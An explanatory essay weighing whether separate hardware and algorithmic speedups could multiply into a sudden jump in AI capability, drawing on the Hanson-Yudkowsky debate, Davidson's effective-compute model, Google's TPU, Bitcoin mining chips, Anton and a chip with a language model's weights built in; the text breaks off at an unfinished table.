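# Can many separate speedups in hardware and algorithms add up to a sudden jump in AI capability?

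## The argument and what it assumes

Most forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) extend a trend in which chips get cheaper, laboratories spend more on them, researchers find better methods, and AI systems become more capable at about the pace of recent years. One argument for expecting a break in that trend is that separate efficiency gains multiply. A program can run faster because people tune its code, find a better algorithm for the same job, or build a chip specialized for that job. If each of these changes made the program ten times faster, all three in one year would make it a thousand times faster. An AI system that gets a thousand times more computation for the same money might do things that forecasters had placed a decade away.

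Five premises have to hold for the conclusion to follow:

1. A single change can give a large speedup, a factor of ten or more.
2. Several such changes are available, and making one of them does not use up the others.
3. Their effects multiply.
4. They can arrive within months of one another.
5. The resulting speed becomes capability, so that the AI system does new things and does not merely do the old ones more cheaply.

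The conclusion needs all five premises, so it is less likely than any one of them. If each premise has an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the conclusion has a 33 percent chance. Whether the jump is sudden depends only on the timing. Two twentyfold speedups multiply to 400 whether they come in the same spring or ten years apart, but ten years apart they look like ordinary progress. A discontinuity here means a step that brings many years of progress at the previous rate all at once, and the usual thresholds are ten years and a hundred years.

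### Machines and measures

A speedup is the factor by which a change cuts the time, energy, money or computation needed for the same result. For the same machine, this factor can differ a good deal between the four, so "30 times" means little unless it is clear which one was measured.

A central processing unit (CPU) can run any program, but this flexibility means it spends much of its energy fetching and decoding instructions. A graphics processing unit (GPU) also runs many programs, but it applies each instruction to a large batch of numbers at once. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a grid of logic blocks whose connections the user can set after the chip is made. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) is a chip designed for one algorithm or a narrow family of them. Stanford's *Hardware Specialization* (2025), a lecture in the university's parallel computing course, gives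 rules of thumb for work done per watt. Compared with a CPU running well-written code, a GPU does about 10 times as much, Google's neural-network chip about 20 times, an FPGA perhaps 50 times (the lecture treats this figure as unsettled), and a chip with one fixed function 100 to 1,000 times or more. The fixed-function figure applies only when arithmetic is the bottleneck and does not use floating-point, the format with a movable decimal point in which developers train nearly all neural networks. Designing such a chip also costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars.

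Training fits a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to data. Inference runs the trained model to produce answers. A chip can be excellent at inference and useless for training. Inference speed can mean latency, which is how long one user waits for a result, or throughput, which is how much work the machine completes per second for all users together.

Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), a chip built for neural networks and analysed in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017), shows how much these distinctions matter. *A Domain-Specific Architecture for Deep Neural Networks*, a later article by Google's engineers, reported that the developer of one application wanted 99 percent of answers within 7 milliseconds. Under that limit, the CPU reached 42 percent of its best throughput, the GPU 37 percent and the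 TPU 80 percent. Removing the limit would therefore shrink the TPU's lead over the GPU on that application by a factor of a little over two, without any change to either chip. The size of the speedup also depends on whether one measures time or energy. Across six applications, the TPU ran 29 times as fast as the CPU, chip against chip. Per watt, it did 34 times as much work with the host server's power included and 83 times as much with it excluded.

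Improvements in training methods need another unit because they change what a given amount of arithmetic achieves. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, that developers use for training or inference. The compute-equivalent gain of a new training method is how many times as much compute the old method would need to match its results. If a model takes 10²⁴ operations to train with the new method and would have taken 10²⁵ with the old one, the gain is 10. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it.

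### From 1.5 times to 400 times

A web forum discussion of Google's use of machine learning to lay out its AI chips includes a short worked example of multiplying speedups. One participant doubted that better layouts would matter much and guessed at a gain of about 10 percent. Another replied that larger gains would come from custom hardware, which could speed up narrow AI applications by 10 to 1,000 times, and cited three recent speedups as evidence. A really good linear-algebra library runs about 1.5 times as fast as a merely good one, GPUs improve on CPUs by 5 to 10 times for deep learning, and TPUs improve on Google's earlier machines by 15 to 30 times. Multiplying these gives a range from 1.5 × 5 × 15 ≈ 112 to 1.5 × 10 × 30 = 450, which the participant rounded to "100x-400x".

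The factors multiply because each one divides the remaining time. A job that takes 450 seconds drops to 300 with the better library, to 30 with a machine ten times as fast, and to 1 with a machine thirty times as fast as that one. This works only if every change acts on all of the remaining time. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The base-10 logarithms of 1.5, 10 and 30 are 0.18, 1.00 and 1.48, which add up to 2.65, the logarithm of 450. The library contributes 7 percent of that total. Nine successive doublings would give a slightly larger total, 2.71, so a large overall speedup does not show that any single step was large.

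Google's own measurements do not support the top of the range. The TPU was 15.3 times as fast as the GPU and 29.2 times as fast as the CPU, so the "15 to 30" comes from comparisons with two different machines. Multiplying the GPU's advantage over the CPU by 30 therefore counts the step from CPU to GPU twice.

| Step | Forum answer | Google's measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Better linear-algebra library | 1.5 | none (1.5 assumed) |
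| CPU to GPU | 5 to 10 | 1.9 |
| GPU to TPU | 15 to 30 | 15.3 |
| Product | 112 to 450 | about 44 |

One could keep the forum's figure of 5 to 10 for the GPU and follow it with 15.3, which gives 115 to 230. But that combines a figure for deep learning in general with one for inference under a strict response limit, and the two may not be compatible. A 44-fold speedup is still large, though it is only about a tenth of 450.

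A more serious problem with the example is that the TPU replaced the GPU, so the two gains were never combined in one system. If B is twice as fast as A, and C is three times as fast as B, then C is six times as fast as A, simply by arithmetic. The chain therefore cannot show that separate improvements to one system would multiply. A library tuned for a CPU doesn't carry over to a TPU either, because a TPU needs its own software. The argument for a sudden jump needs changes that can be combined, such as a better algorithm that still runs well on the new chip.

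### Effective compute as a product

Tom Davidson stated the multiplicative picture formally in a report on the speed of AI progress for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In his framework the effective compute of the largest training run is

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP.

"Software" stands for the quality of the training algorithms. In Davidson's example, one FLOP with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software, a compute-equivalent gain of 10. Taking logarithms turns the product for effective compute into a sum, and the rate of change of a logarithm is a growth rate, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of its three factors. If software, chips and budgets each double in a year, effective compute grows eightfold.

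The formula converts a one-off speedup into years of progress. In a simple version of Davidson's model, without AI systems that help with the research, effective compute grows by about half an order of magnitude (a factor of 3.2) a year on average. At that rate, a sudden factor of 400 equals 5.2 years of progress and a factor of 44 equals 3.3. Ten years of progress, the lower threshold for a discontinuity, would take a factor of 100,000, so even the generous reading of the forum's chain would fall short if it were delivered in one day and applied to training. But Google designed the first TPU for inference and kept buying GPUs to train its models, so the TPU's factor of 15 does not belong in this formula.

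The case for a sudden jump is strongest if the gap in effective compute between partial and full automation is small, because even a smaller speedup could then be enough. Davidson's best guess is that AI able to perform all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times the effective compute of AI able to perform a fifth of them, weighted by economic value, but he finds anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. A 44-fold speedup would more than cover a 10-fold gap, but it would cover less than half of a 10,000-fold gap on a logarithmic scale.

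Davidson assumes, without testing it, that the separate speedups multiply. He treats every advance in algorithms as reducing the compute needed for a given capability, leaves data out of the model, and assumes that capabilities improve continuously with research effort. He then adjusts his forecast by eye for the kinds of discontinuity that the model cannot represent.

### Where the argument comes from

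The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated sudden AI progress in a series of blog posts in late 2008, later reprinted as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their word for very rapid self-improvement. Yudkowsky expected it mainly because of recursion, in which an AI system improves the abilities it uses to make improvements. His post *Hard Takeoff* added several sources of sudden gains that don't need recursion. An AI system might get access to far more computers, one insight might lead to many others, or hardware might be so far ahead of theory that the first good algorithm would have enormous computing speed available to it. The efficiency argument depends on this last kind of gain, which comes from slack, meaning available efficiency that nobody is using.

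Yudkowsky was cautious about how much capability extra speed would bring. For an AI system somewhere between brute-force search and human thought, he supposed that 10,000 times the computing power might yield only a tenfold increase in the rate at which it improves things. If the same fourth-root rule held for smaller gains, which is a further guess, the forum's factor of 400 would yield a factor of 4.5. He thought tenfold was quite enough, because every later improvement would then run on the larger machine and help to produce the next. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he named the returns on reinvested cognitive work as the key issue. Without that feedback, the efficiency argument needs the speedups alone to produce the whole jump.

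Hanson replied with the case of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computer tools could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart led a skilled team on that plan, and in 1968 he showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have saved it, because most tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users. He did, however, list "lumpy design", where quality depends on a few crucial choices, among the conditions that let one competitor pull far ahead. Engelbart is a single case, and Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools did too little to help people build better tools. But the premise that single changes give large speedups amounts to a claim that efficiency is lumpy, and one can look for lumpiness in the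 historical record.

The question of whether speedups multiply came up explicitly in 2023, when *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (Cannell, 2023) argued against the idea of a jump within days or hours. Cannell's earlier post, *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, had traced that idea to two assumptions, that the brain is inefficient hardware and that the mind is inefficient software. A critic in the discussion replied that many routes led to gains of several orders of magnitude: building more GPUs, connecting chips with light, using reversible computing (which in principle wastes far less energy), or growing neural tissue to compute with. Cannell objected that chip output takes time to expand, that computing tissue was very far from practical, and that the gains from GPUs and tissue "do not multiply together". He was right on this last point, because tissue and GPUs are alternatives, and a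 calculation moved to one no longer runs on the other.

Cannell's opponents fairly replied that a takeoff through software or a takeoff through hardware would be enough on its own, so only one route has to work. But this supports a different claim, because having several alternatives makes it more likely that some large gain exists without showing that several gains will combine. Cannell himself expected mostly smooth progress to an enormous transformation around 2048.

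### What each side would expect to see

If the argument for a sudden jump is sound, the history of computing should contain many single-step improvements of tenfold or more, as well as known efficiencies that went unused until somebody had a reason to adopt them. Combining improvements should give nearly the product of their separate gains. Large gains should sometimes come in clusters, perhaps because one event, such as a new kind of model or a surge in demand, makes several worth pursuing at once. AI capability should also jump when costs drop suddenly.

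People who expect steady progress, such as the researcher Paul Christiano, would expect the record to show mostly small gains, with large ones only on problems that few people had worked on. Combined gains should be smaller than the product of the individual gains, because two improvements often remove the same waste. One participant in the forum discussion made a similar point about hardware. The moves from CPU to GPU to TPU raised the share of a chip's transistors that do useful arithmetic, but that share cannot pass 100 percent, and he thought less than a factor of ten remained. The defender of custom chips largely agreed, estimating that TPUs were within about a factor of four of the practical optimum for their own tasks. He placed more hope in new kinds of model, for which a suitable chip might one day follow in days instead of years. A chip engineer in the same discussion, pressed for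 a number, guessed that specialised hardware would bring a doubling in three years.

The first TPU offers some evidence for both sides. From 2006 Google considered GPUs, FPGAs and custom chips for its data centres but held off, because the few programs that would benefit could run on spare capacity at almost no cost. In 2013 a projection showed that three minutes of voice search per user per day would double the company's computing needs. Google had the chip in service fifteen months after starting the project, and the gain over the GPU exceeded its target of a tenfold improvement in cost-performance. Google had left this slack for seven years and took it up quickly once it had a reason to. Yet it wanted the chip so that it could avoid doubling its data centres, and the speedup mainly saved it money.

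## How a dedicated chip speeds up an algorithm

A dedicated chip does the same arithmetic as an ordinary processor, with the same kind of transistors. It is faster mostly because it skips the steps that a processor needs to be able to run any program. How much it can skip depends on the algorithm, so some algorithms run a thousand times faster on a dedicated chip while others hardly gain.

Most of the savings are in energy. Using less energy per operation allows a chip to run faster because its power is limited, and power is energy per operation multiplied by operations per second. A 100-watt chip that uses 140 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation can do at most about 700 billion operations per second, however many processors fit on it. At one picojoule per operation, the limit would be 100 trillion.

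### One subtraction in an ordinary processor

The figure of 140 picojoules comes from *Understanding Sources of Inefficiency in General-Purpose Chips* (Hameed, Qadeer and colleagues, 2011), which examined how a general-purpose chip with four processors uses energy when it compresses high-definition video. The researchers chose this task because companies already sold dedicated chips for it, which they could use for comparison. The general-purpose chip used about 500 times as much energy per frame as a dedicated one. The factor is approximate because they had to convert the dedicated chip's figures from an older manufacturing process.

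Video compression saves space by describing each block of a picture as a small change from a similar block in an earlier frame. To find the best match, the encoder tries the block at many positions in the earlier frame. At each position, it subtracts each pixel from the corresponding one and adds up the absolute differences.

For one of those subtractions, the processor fetches an instruction from a small memory on the chip and decodes it. It reads two numbers from its registers, passes them through several stages of circuitry, subtracts them and writes the result back. Other instructions have to load the pixels, calculate their addresses and check whether the loop has finished. Each instruction uses about 140 picojoules. The subtraction itself, on numbers 8 to 16 bits long, uses only a few tenths of a picojoule, so well under 1 percent of the energy goes to the arithmetic.

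No single overhead accounts for the waste. Removing the fetching and decoding would improve efficiency by less than a third. Removing everything except the arithmetic units would improve it 20-fold, but the dedicated chip would still be 25 times more efficient. Part of that gap presumably comes from the arithmetic units themselves, which handle longer numbers than pixels require and spend many of their cycles on addresses and loop counters.

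A modern CPU also contains a lot of circuitry for reordering instructions and guessing which way a program will branch. This circuitry helps with irregular programs, but it adds overhead with little benefit when a program repeats the same few steps billions of times.

### What specialization removes

Hameed and colleagues then customized their processor in two steps. In the first, they added improvements like those in GPUs and modern CPUs. One instruction handled 8 to 18 numbers at once, the processor issued two or three instructions per cycle, and single instructions replaced some common sequences of instructions. Energy use fell by a factor of 10, but the processor still used 50 times as much energy as the dedicated chip, and about 90 percent of that energy still went to overhead. Packing more than 10 or 20 operations into a general-purpose instruction created new kinds of waste. For example,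 the encoder works with blocks of several sizes, and the small ones left part of an 18-wide unit idle.

In the second step, they built hardware around the algorithm. For the block search, they added a grid that computes 256 absolute differences in one cycle and sums them without sending intermediate results back to a register. Special registers held the pixels and could shift the whole comparison image by one position in a single cycle, which eliminated most of the loading and address arithmetic. They called the resulting instructions "magic" because a programmer could not easily derive them from the code. The whole encoder's energy use was then 160 times lower than at the start and within a factor of three of the dedicated chip's.

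The encoder's final stage, which packs the output into as few bits as possible, improved less than the others because each of its steps depends on the one before. General parallel hardware sped it up by a factor of 1.1, and even custom hardware cut its energy use only eightfold. This stage used 1.7 percent of the encoder's energy at first, but it dominated once the other stages had improved. If it had stayed the same, the encoder's total energy use could not have fallen by more than a factor of 59, since that 1.7 percent would have remained (Amdahl's law).

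Two further limits matter more for AI. Floating-point arithmetic uses about ten times as much energy as the small-integer arithmetic in video compression, so the overhead that a dedicated chip can remove is a smaller share of the total. Hameed and colleagues concluded that a general-purpose machine doing ten floating-point operations at once is already close to the best efficiency possible. If a program uses most of its energy fetching data from memory, a dedicated chip with the same memory will use about as much energy as a general-purpose processor.

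Designers can sometimes get around both limits by changing the algorithm. They can replace floating-point numbers with short integers, or shrink the data until it fits on the chip. *Domain-Specific Hardware* (2020), a set of reading notes on a paper about accelerators, gives an example from neural networks. Compressing the weights made them 30 times smaller, so most networks fit in on-chip memory, where an access takes about a hundredth of the energy of an access to outside memory. In such cases the changes to the algorithm and the hardware produce the speedup together, so counting them as two independent gains would be a mistake.

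### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin mining is an unusually clear example of an algorithm moving to dedicated chips, because its core calculation has stayed the same since 2009. A miner changes a number in a block of transactions, applies a scrambling function called SHA-256 twice, and checks whether the result falls below a threshold. If it doesn't, the miner tries another number, because there is no known way to avoid this trial and error.

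SHA-256 suits a dedicated chip almost perfectly. It consists of 64 rounds of additions, rotations and simple logic on 32-bit integers. A dedicated chip can rotate a number by a fixed distance just by having its wires laid in the rotated order, where a processor would need an instruction. The calculation also uses hardly any memory. Each round depends on the previous one, so a single trial can't go much faster, but the trials are independent of one another. A chip can therefore give every round its own circuitry and pass trials down the line, one stage per clock cycle, so a finished hash comes out every cycle. This greatly raises throughput but does little for latency, which doesn't matter to miners.

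Taylor (2017) traces the history of Bitcoin mining hardware. The network started on CPUs in January 2009. The first public GPU miner appeared in September 2010, open-source FPGA miners in June 2011, and dedicated chips in January 2013. A fast six-core CPU eventually reached 33 million hashes per second, a good Nvidia card 155 million, and a good AMD card 675 million, so moving from CPU to GPU increased speed by a factor of about 5 or 20, depending on the card.

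The table's figures for the GPU, the FPGA board and the Antminer S9 come from Taylor. The speed and power of the Avalon, one of the first dedicated miners, come from mrb's *The Insane Bitcoin ASIC Race*, and its price comes from IEEE Spectrum's *The Bitcoin Arms Race Is On*. The last two columns come from dividing these figures.

| Machine | Billion hashes per second | Watts | Million hashes per joule | Dollars per billion hashes per second |
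|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD 7970 GPU | 0.675 | about 200 | 3.4 | 667 |
| Board with four FPGAs | 0.86 | 39 | 22 | 1,233 |
| Avalon, January 2013 | 66 | about 440 | 150 | 20 |
| Antminer S9, 16-nanometre chips | 13,500 | 1,323 | 10,200 | 0.16 |

The FPGA used less energy than a GPU of the same speed but cost more to buy. The Avalon beat the GPU on both measures, computing 44 times as many hashes per joule and costing 1/34 as much for the same hash rate. ZeptoBars' *Avalon* (2013), a report by a group that photographs the insides of chips, noted that one Avalon chip matched an entire AMD 6970 graphics card while drawing about 2.5 watts. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* for estimating Bitcoin's electricity use, miners soon replaced GPUs and FPGAs with dedicated chips.

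The step from the Avalon to the S9 was larger still, a factor of 68 in hashes per joule, but very little of it came from better design. In *The Accelerator Wall*, Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019) used the data sheets of 2,613 CPUs and GPUs to model how much faster a chip should get from better transistors alone. Dividing a chip's actual gain by this predicted gain gives what they call the chip specialization return, the part that comes from better algorithms, software and design.

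In hashes per second per square millimetre of chip, the best dedicated chip for cryptocurrency mining was about 600,000 times as fast as an old AMD CPU and almost 600 times as fast as the slowest dedicated chip. The first move to dedicated hardware therefore gave a gain of about 1,000 times. Better transistors contributed a factor of about 300 to the later 600-fold gain, and better design contributed a factor of about 2. On a logarithmic scale, the first move accounts for 52 percent of the total gain, transistors for 43 percent and later design work for 5 percent.

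The transistor gain came unusually fast because miners started far behind the most advanced manufacturing. The Avalon's makers used an inexpensive process that, as IEEE Spectrum noted, had been cutting edge in 2002. Chip processes are labelled by a length in nanometres, and smaller ones give more and faster transistors. Within 15 months, miners went from 110 nanometres to 28, which by simple geometry fits about 15 times as many transistors into the same area. By mid-2015 they had reached 16 nanometres, then the most advanced process, so in two and a half years they had covered more than a decade of the chip industry's manufacturing progress.

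Mining therefore supports part of the argument for a sudden jump. Specialization gave a thousandfold gain, and moving to newer manufacturing processes gave a second large gain. The two multiplied, and most of both arrived within about three years. But the second gain was possible only because the first dedicated miners used an old process. AI chips already use processes at or near the newest, so they can't get a similar gain by catching up.

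The extra speed also did not produce more coins, because Bitcoin adjusts the difficulty of the search so that a new block takes ten minutes on average. By Taylor's estimate, the network in July 2017 was computing 850 billion times as many hashes per second as at the start, but blocks still took about ten minutes.

### Google's first TPU

The TPU's lead over the processors it replaced was much smaller than the mining chips' lead, although Google's engineers used the same methods. Fuchs and Wentzlaff sort these methods into three kinds, and the TPU uses all three. It simplifies the arithmetic by using 8-bit integers, divides the work among many identical units that run in parallel, and has special circuits for particular jobs, such as the non-linear function that a neural network applies after each matrix multiplication.

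The core of the chip is a 256 by 256 grid of multipliers, called a systolic array. The network's weights stay in the grid while the input data flows across it, and each multiplier passes numbers directly to its neighbour. This way, each number read from memory is used in many multiplications, and the chip avoids many reads and writes to registers and memory.

The TPU's 15-fold speedup over the GPU and 29-fold speedup over the CPU are averages over six applications, weighted by how much Google used each. Jouppi and colleagues found that the speedup varied widely by application. The TPU was 71 times as fast as the CPU on one image-recognition network, but only 1.2 times as fast on one network for processing sequences.

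The TPU's measured lead also depended on the CPU's software. The TPU worked with 8-bit integers, while the CPU ran the networks in floating point. When Google's engineers rewrote one network to use 8-bit integers on the CPU, it ran about 3.5 times as fast. If the other five had gained as much, the TPU's 29-fold lead would have shrunk to about 8-fold. A good part of the lead would then come from lower precision, which the CPU could also have used with considerable programming work.

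Memory also limited the TPU's speed. A mining chip needs almost no outside data, but a chip running a neural network has to load the network's weights, and on several of the six applications the TPU's multipliers sat idle much of the time while the weights loaded. Jouppi and colleagues estimated that the GPU's faster memory would have tripled the TPU's throughput.

### Anton

The Anton machines are supercomputers built for molecular dynamics, the simulation of how the atoms in a protein move. They address a problem that adding ordinary computers cannot solve. A simulation advances in steps of about 2.5 femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second), and each step depends on the positions from the step before. Proteins often take microseconds or milliseconds to fold or change shape, and simulating one millisecond takes 400 billion steps in sequence. A second computer can run a separate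 simulation, but it can't start the later half of the first one until the earlier half is finished.

D. E. Shaw Research, a private laboratory, put the first Anton machine into service in 2008. It linked 512 dedicated chips. Each chip had hard-wired circuits that calculated the forces between pairs of atoms, and a network passed short messages between chips with very little delay. In 2009 its designers reported that Anton could simulate 16.4 microseconds per day for a protein in water, a system of 23,558 atoms. That is about 13 millionths of a second of computing time per step. The machine made simulations of about a millisecond possible, roughly a hundred times as long as the longest before it.

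Anton thus greatly reduced latency, which Bitcoin's design does not take into account. Its successor, Anton 2, simulated 85 microseconds a day on the same test in 2014 and, according to its designers, was 180 times as fast as any general-purpose machine. It was about 5 times as fast as the first Anton had been six years earlier, partly because of a newer manufacturing process. As in mining, the first move to dedicated hardware brought the largest gain.

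### The accelerator wall

Fuchs and Wentzlaff found the same pattern outside mining. For each application in the table, they measured how much the chips had improved and used their model to estimate how much of the gain came from design. They then projected how much further performance could rise before transistors stop shrinking, which they assumed would happen at 5 nanometres.

| Application | Total gain in performance | Part due to design | Further gain projected |
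|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated mining chips | almost 600 | about 2 | 2 to 20 |
| Dedicated video-decoding chips | 64 | below 1 for the best chips | 3 to 130 |
| Graphics on GPUs | 13 to 16 | 1.0 to 1.6 | 1.4 to 2.5 |
| Image-recognition networks on FPGAs | 9 to 24 | up to 6 | 2.1 to 3.4 |

A chip designer can arrange a fixed calculation on a fixed number of transistors in only so many useful ways. Once a design is close to the best arrangement, further progress depends on more or better transistors. Fuchs and Wentzlaff call this limit the accelerator wall. The one algorithmic trick they mention for Bitcoin mining, ASICBoost, gave a one-time improvement of 20 percent. CoinDesk (2020) reported that no new technology had overtaken dedicated miners the way each earlier type of hardware had overtaken the last.

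Designers still contribute when the design factor is 1. The fastest video decoder had about 36 times as many transistors as the oldest one, and keeping all of them usefully busy takes skill. The model counts that work as part of the gain from transistors, so it probably understates what designers contribute. This doesn't make a sudden gain from design any more likely, because the work only improves performance as new transistors become available.

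Neural networks on FPGAs are the best evidence that design can contribute more. Within four years, engineers made up to six times better use of a given amount of hardware, partly by finding ways to calculate the same result with less computation. Fuchs and Wentzlaff attributed this to the youth of the field and expected the gains to level off as it matured. The fastest designs give that expectation some support, because they led by using more of the FPGA's resources rather than by using them better. Still, every new kind of model could start another period of rapid gains.

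Fuchs and Wentzlaff projected that mining chips would eventually reach between 24 and 82 billion hashes per joule. CriptoNoticias, a cryptocurrency news site, lists a later machine, the Antminer S19 XP, at 21.5 joules per trillion hashes, or about 47 billion hashes per joule. That is within the projected range and 4.6 times as efficient as the S9. But the projection treated 5 nanometres as the final stage of chip manufacturing, and factories have since reached 3 nanometres, so the limit is further off than projected.

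AI has largely made its first move to dedicated hardware. Today's GPUs contain special units for multiplying matrices, and Google has produced TPUs for over a decade. A thousandfold gain like the one in mining would now require an important algorithm that still runs on badly suited hardware.

### What a new chip takes

Chip companies commonly allow two to three years from the first specification of an advanced chip to volume production. Designers have to describe the circuit, check it by simulation, lay it out and send it to a factory, which needs several months to make the first samples. Fixing a mistake at that point is expensive because the factory must make new masks, the stencils that carry the circuit pattern. Google took only fifteen months for its first TPU.

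Makers of Bitcoin mining chips developed them faster, mainly by accepting more risk. IEEE Spectrum reported that the makers of the Avalon mining machine had chips and finished machines within five months of customers paying in advance. According to ZeptoBars' *Bitfury* (2013), the anonymous designer of a later mining chip skipped the usual shared test run and went straight to a full set of masks. It was the designer's first chip, and it worked the first time. Delay was costly because the competition grew so quickly. Taylor calculated that a typical mining machine earned more than half of its lifetime income in its first three months.

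Butterfly Labs, a company in Kansas, began taking orders for dedicated miners in June 2012 and planned to ship them in November. But its chip needed four to eight times as much power as expected, so the company had to redesign every product, and it took almost a year to clear the backlog. The masks alone cost about $500,000, even though the chip used a 65-nanometre process that was several generations old. In an earlier paper quoted on the Bitcoin Wiki, Taylor put the cost of designing a chip for the newest process at $100 million or more.

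Which algorithms get a chip depends on these costs. If a dedicated chip does the same work *k* times more cheaply, it saves a fraction 1 − 1/*k* of what the owner would have spent on ordinary hardware. At a design cost of $100 million, a tenfold saving pays off once that spending passes $111 million, and a thousandfold saving at just over $100 million. Beyond a factor of ten, the decision therefore depends far more on the amount of work to be done than on the size of the speedup. *ASIC Clouds* (Magaki, Khazraee and colleagues, 2016) accordingly proposed data centres full of dedicated chips for computations that are large, long-running and in constant demand.

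An algorithm that few people use may go without a suitable chip for years, however large the potential speedup. A surge in demand could then make the chip worth building very quickly, which supports the argument for a sudden jump. But designing the chip would still take a year or more, and developers would see the demand growing, so competitors and forecasters would have time to notice.

### Which algorithms suit a dedicated chip

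The algorithm has to stay fixed for as long as it takes to design the chip and earn back its cost. SHA-256 met this condition because changing it would have meant changing Bitcoin itself. AI models change much faster. According to the survey *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (Xu, Banerjee and Gupta, 2025), when a model uses an operation that the chip's designers did not foresee, such as a new variant of attention (the step in which a language model relates each word to the others), the chip has to send that part of the work back to an ordinary processor. The transfer can use up much of the time and energy that the chip was supposed to save.

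The work must also divide into many independent pieces. Fuchs and Wentzlaff represent a calculation as a graph in which each step points to the steps that need its result. Even with unlimited hardware, the calculation takes at least as long as its longest chain of dependent steps. The only general way around this limit is to store every possible answer in advance, in a table that grows exponentially with the size of the input. A 64-bit input would need 18 billion billion entries. The limit hardly matters for mining, because the trials are independent, but it mattered a great deal for the last stage of the video encoder.

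Regularity helps because it lets the designer decide in advance where each number will be at each moment. Xu and colleagues note that chips built for dense grids of numbers lose efficiency when most entries are zero, when inputs vary in length, or when different inputs go through different parts of the model. Some units then sit idle while others are overloaded, or the system pads short inputs with useless data to make them fit.

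Finally, the algorithm should do a lot of arithmetic on each number it fetches. Large language models meet this condition only part of the time. While a model reads a prompt, it can process many words together, and the speed of arithmetic limits how fast it runs. Xu and colleagues explain that the speed of memory is the limit when the model writes its answer one word at a time, because the chip has to fetch large amounts of data for each new word. Adding more multipliers does little to speed up writing. To write much faster, a chip would have to keep the model's weights closer to the circuits that do the arithmetic.

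## Language models built into chips

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Many models use all their weights for every token. The weights don't fit in the small memory on a GPU's processor, so the GPU keeps them in separate memory chips and reads them all again for each token.

### The bandwidth ceiling

Bandwidth is the number of bytes a processor can read from its memory per second. It sets a ceiling on the speed for one user:

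tokens per second = bandwidth / bytes of weights read per token.

Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 8 billion weights, which take up 16 gigabytes (GB) at 16 bits (two bytes) each. Nvidia's H200, a GPU for data centres, reads about 4,800 GB per second. If it reads all the weights once for each token, it can generate at most 4,800 / 16 = 300 tokens per second. According to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*, Nvidia's own figure for the H200 on this model is about 230 tokens per second, which would be 77 percent of that limit, assuming 16-bit weights.

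The arithmetic for each token takes about 16 microseconds, while reading the weights takes 3.3 milliseconds, about 200 times as long. Each token requires one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 16 billion operations in total, and the H200 can do nearly 1,000 trillion a second.

Developers can raise the speed without a new chip. Storing each weight in 4 bits shrinks the model to 4 GB and raises the ceiling to 1,200 tokens per second. Developers can also build a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its parts for each token. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so reading the weights once can yield several tokens. All three methods cut memory traffic that a dedicated chip would also remove, so adopting them reduces the chip's advantage.

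Some chip companies instead keep the weights in fast memory on the processor. heise online cites independent measurements by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, in which Groq's chips ran Llama 3.1 8B at 609 tokens per second, SambaNova's at 916 and Cerebras's at 1,936. This kind of memory takes up a lot of silicon. Each Cerebras processor is made from an entire wafer, the disc that other companies cut into dozens of chips, and uses 15 kilowatts.

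### Taalas's HC1

Taalas, a Toronto start-up founded in 2023, went further and built the weights of Llama 3.1 8B into the circuit. Its HC1 chip never has to fetch them, so the bandwidth ceiling doesn't apply. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the chip in a 6-nanometre process, with 53 billion transistors on 815 square millimetres. That is 6.6 transistors per weight, including all the circuits for arithmetic. Ordinary on-chip memory needs six transistors to store one bit, so even 3-bit weights would take 18 transistors each, or 144 billion in total.

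Taalas reports more than 17,000 tokens per second for one user in its own laboratory, with a prompt and an answer of 1,000 tokens each. A GPU would need 57 times the H200's bandwidth to reach that speed with 16-bit weights. heise online saw almost 16,000 tokens per second in Taalas's public chatbot, which supports the claim, but found no independent benchmarks.

Part of the HC1's lead over the GPU comes from lower precision. The HC1 stores its weights in a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit numbers, and Taalas admits that this makes its answers somewhat worse than those of a GPU running at higher precision. A GPU could generate at most 1,600 tokens per second with 3-bit weights, or 800 with 6-bit weights. The HC1 is 11 to 21 times as fast as these limits, and 74 times as fast as the 230 tokens per second reported for the H200. Lower precision also gave Google's first TPU part of its lead over the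 CPU.

The HC1 was also a smaller improvement over the fastest hardware already in use. It is about 9 times as fast as Cerebras's processor, which is about 8 times as fast as the H200. On a logarithmic scale, buyers could already get about half of the gain before Taalas announced its chip in February 2026, though from a far larger processor that uses more power.

The HC1 runs only Llama 3.1 8B. Its users can change how much text the model takes into account and add a small set of extra weights to adjust its behaviour. But nobody can train a model on the chip, because training changes the weights and the chip's weights are fixed. Reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts at a task, needs attempts from the latest version of the model, so the chip would soon be too out of date to generate them. The HC1's speedup is therefore not a factor in Davidson's formula for the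 effective compute of a training run.

### Speed for one user and cost per token

A speed ratio of 74 for one user doesn't make each token 74 times cheaper, because a GPU normally serves many users at once. It reads the weights once and uses them to write a token for every user, a method called batching. It also has to read a separate cache for each user, which holds intermediate results for the conversation so far. If *N* users share the GPU, the ceiling on their combined speed is

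total tokens per second = *N* × bandwidth / (bytes of weights + *N* × bytes of cache per user).

With 16-bit numbers, Llama 3.1 8B's cache takes up about 131 kilobytes per token of conversation. In a test like Taalas's, the average conversation while the model is writing is about 1,500 tokens long, so each user's cache is about 0.2 GB. These are the resulting ceilings for an H200:

| Users | GB read per round of tokens | Total tokens per second | Tokens per second for each user |
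|---|---|---|---|
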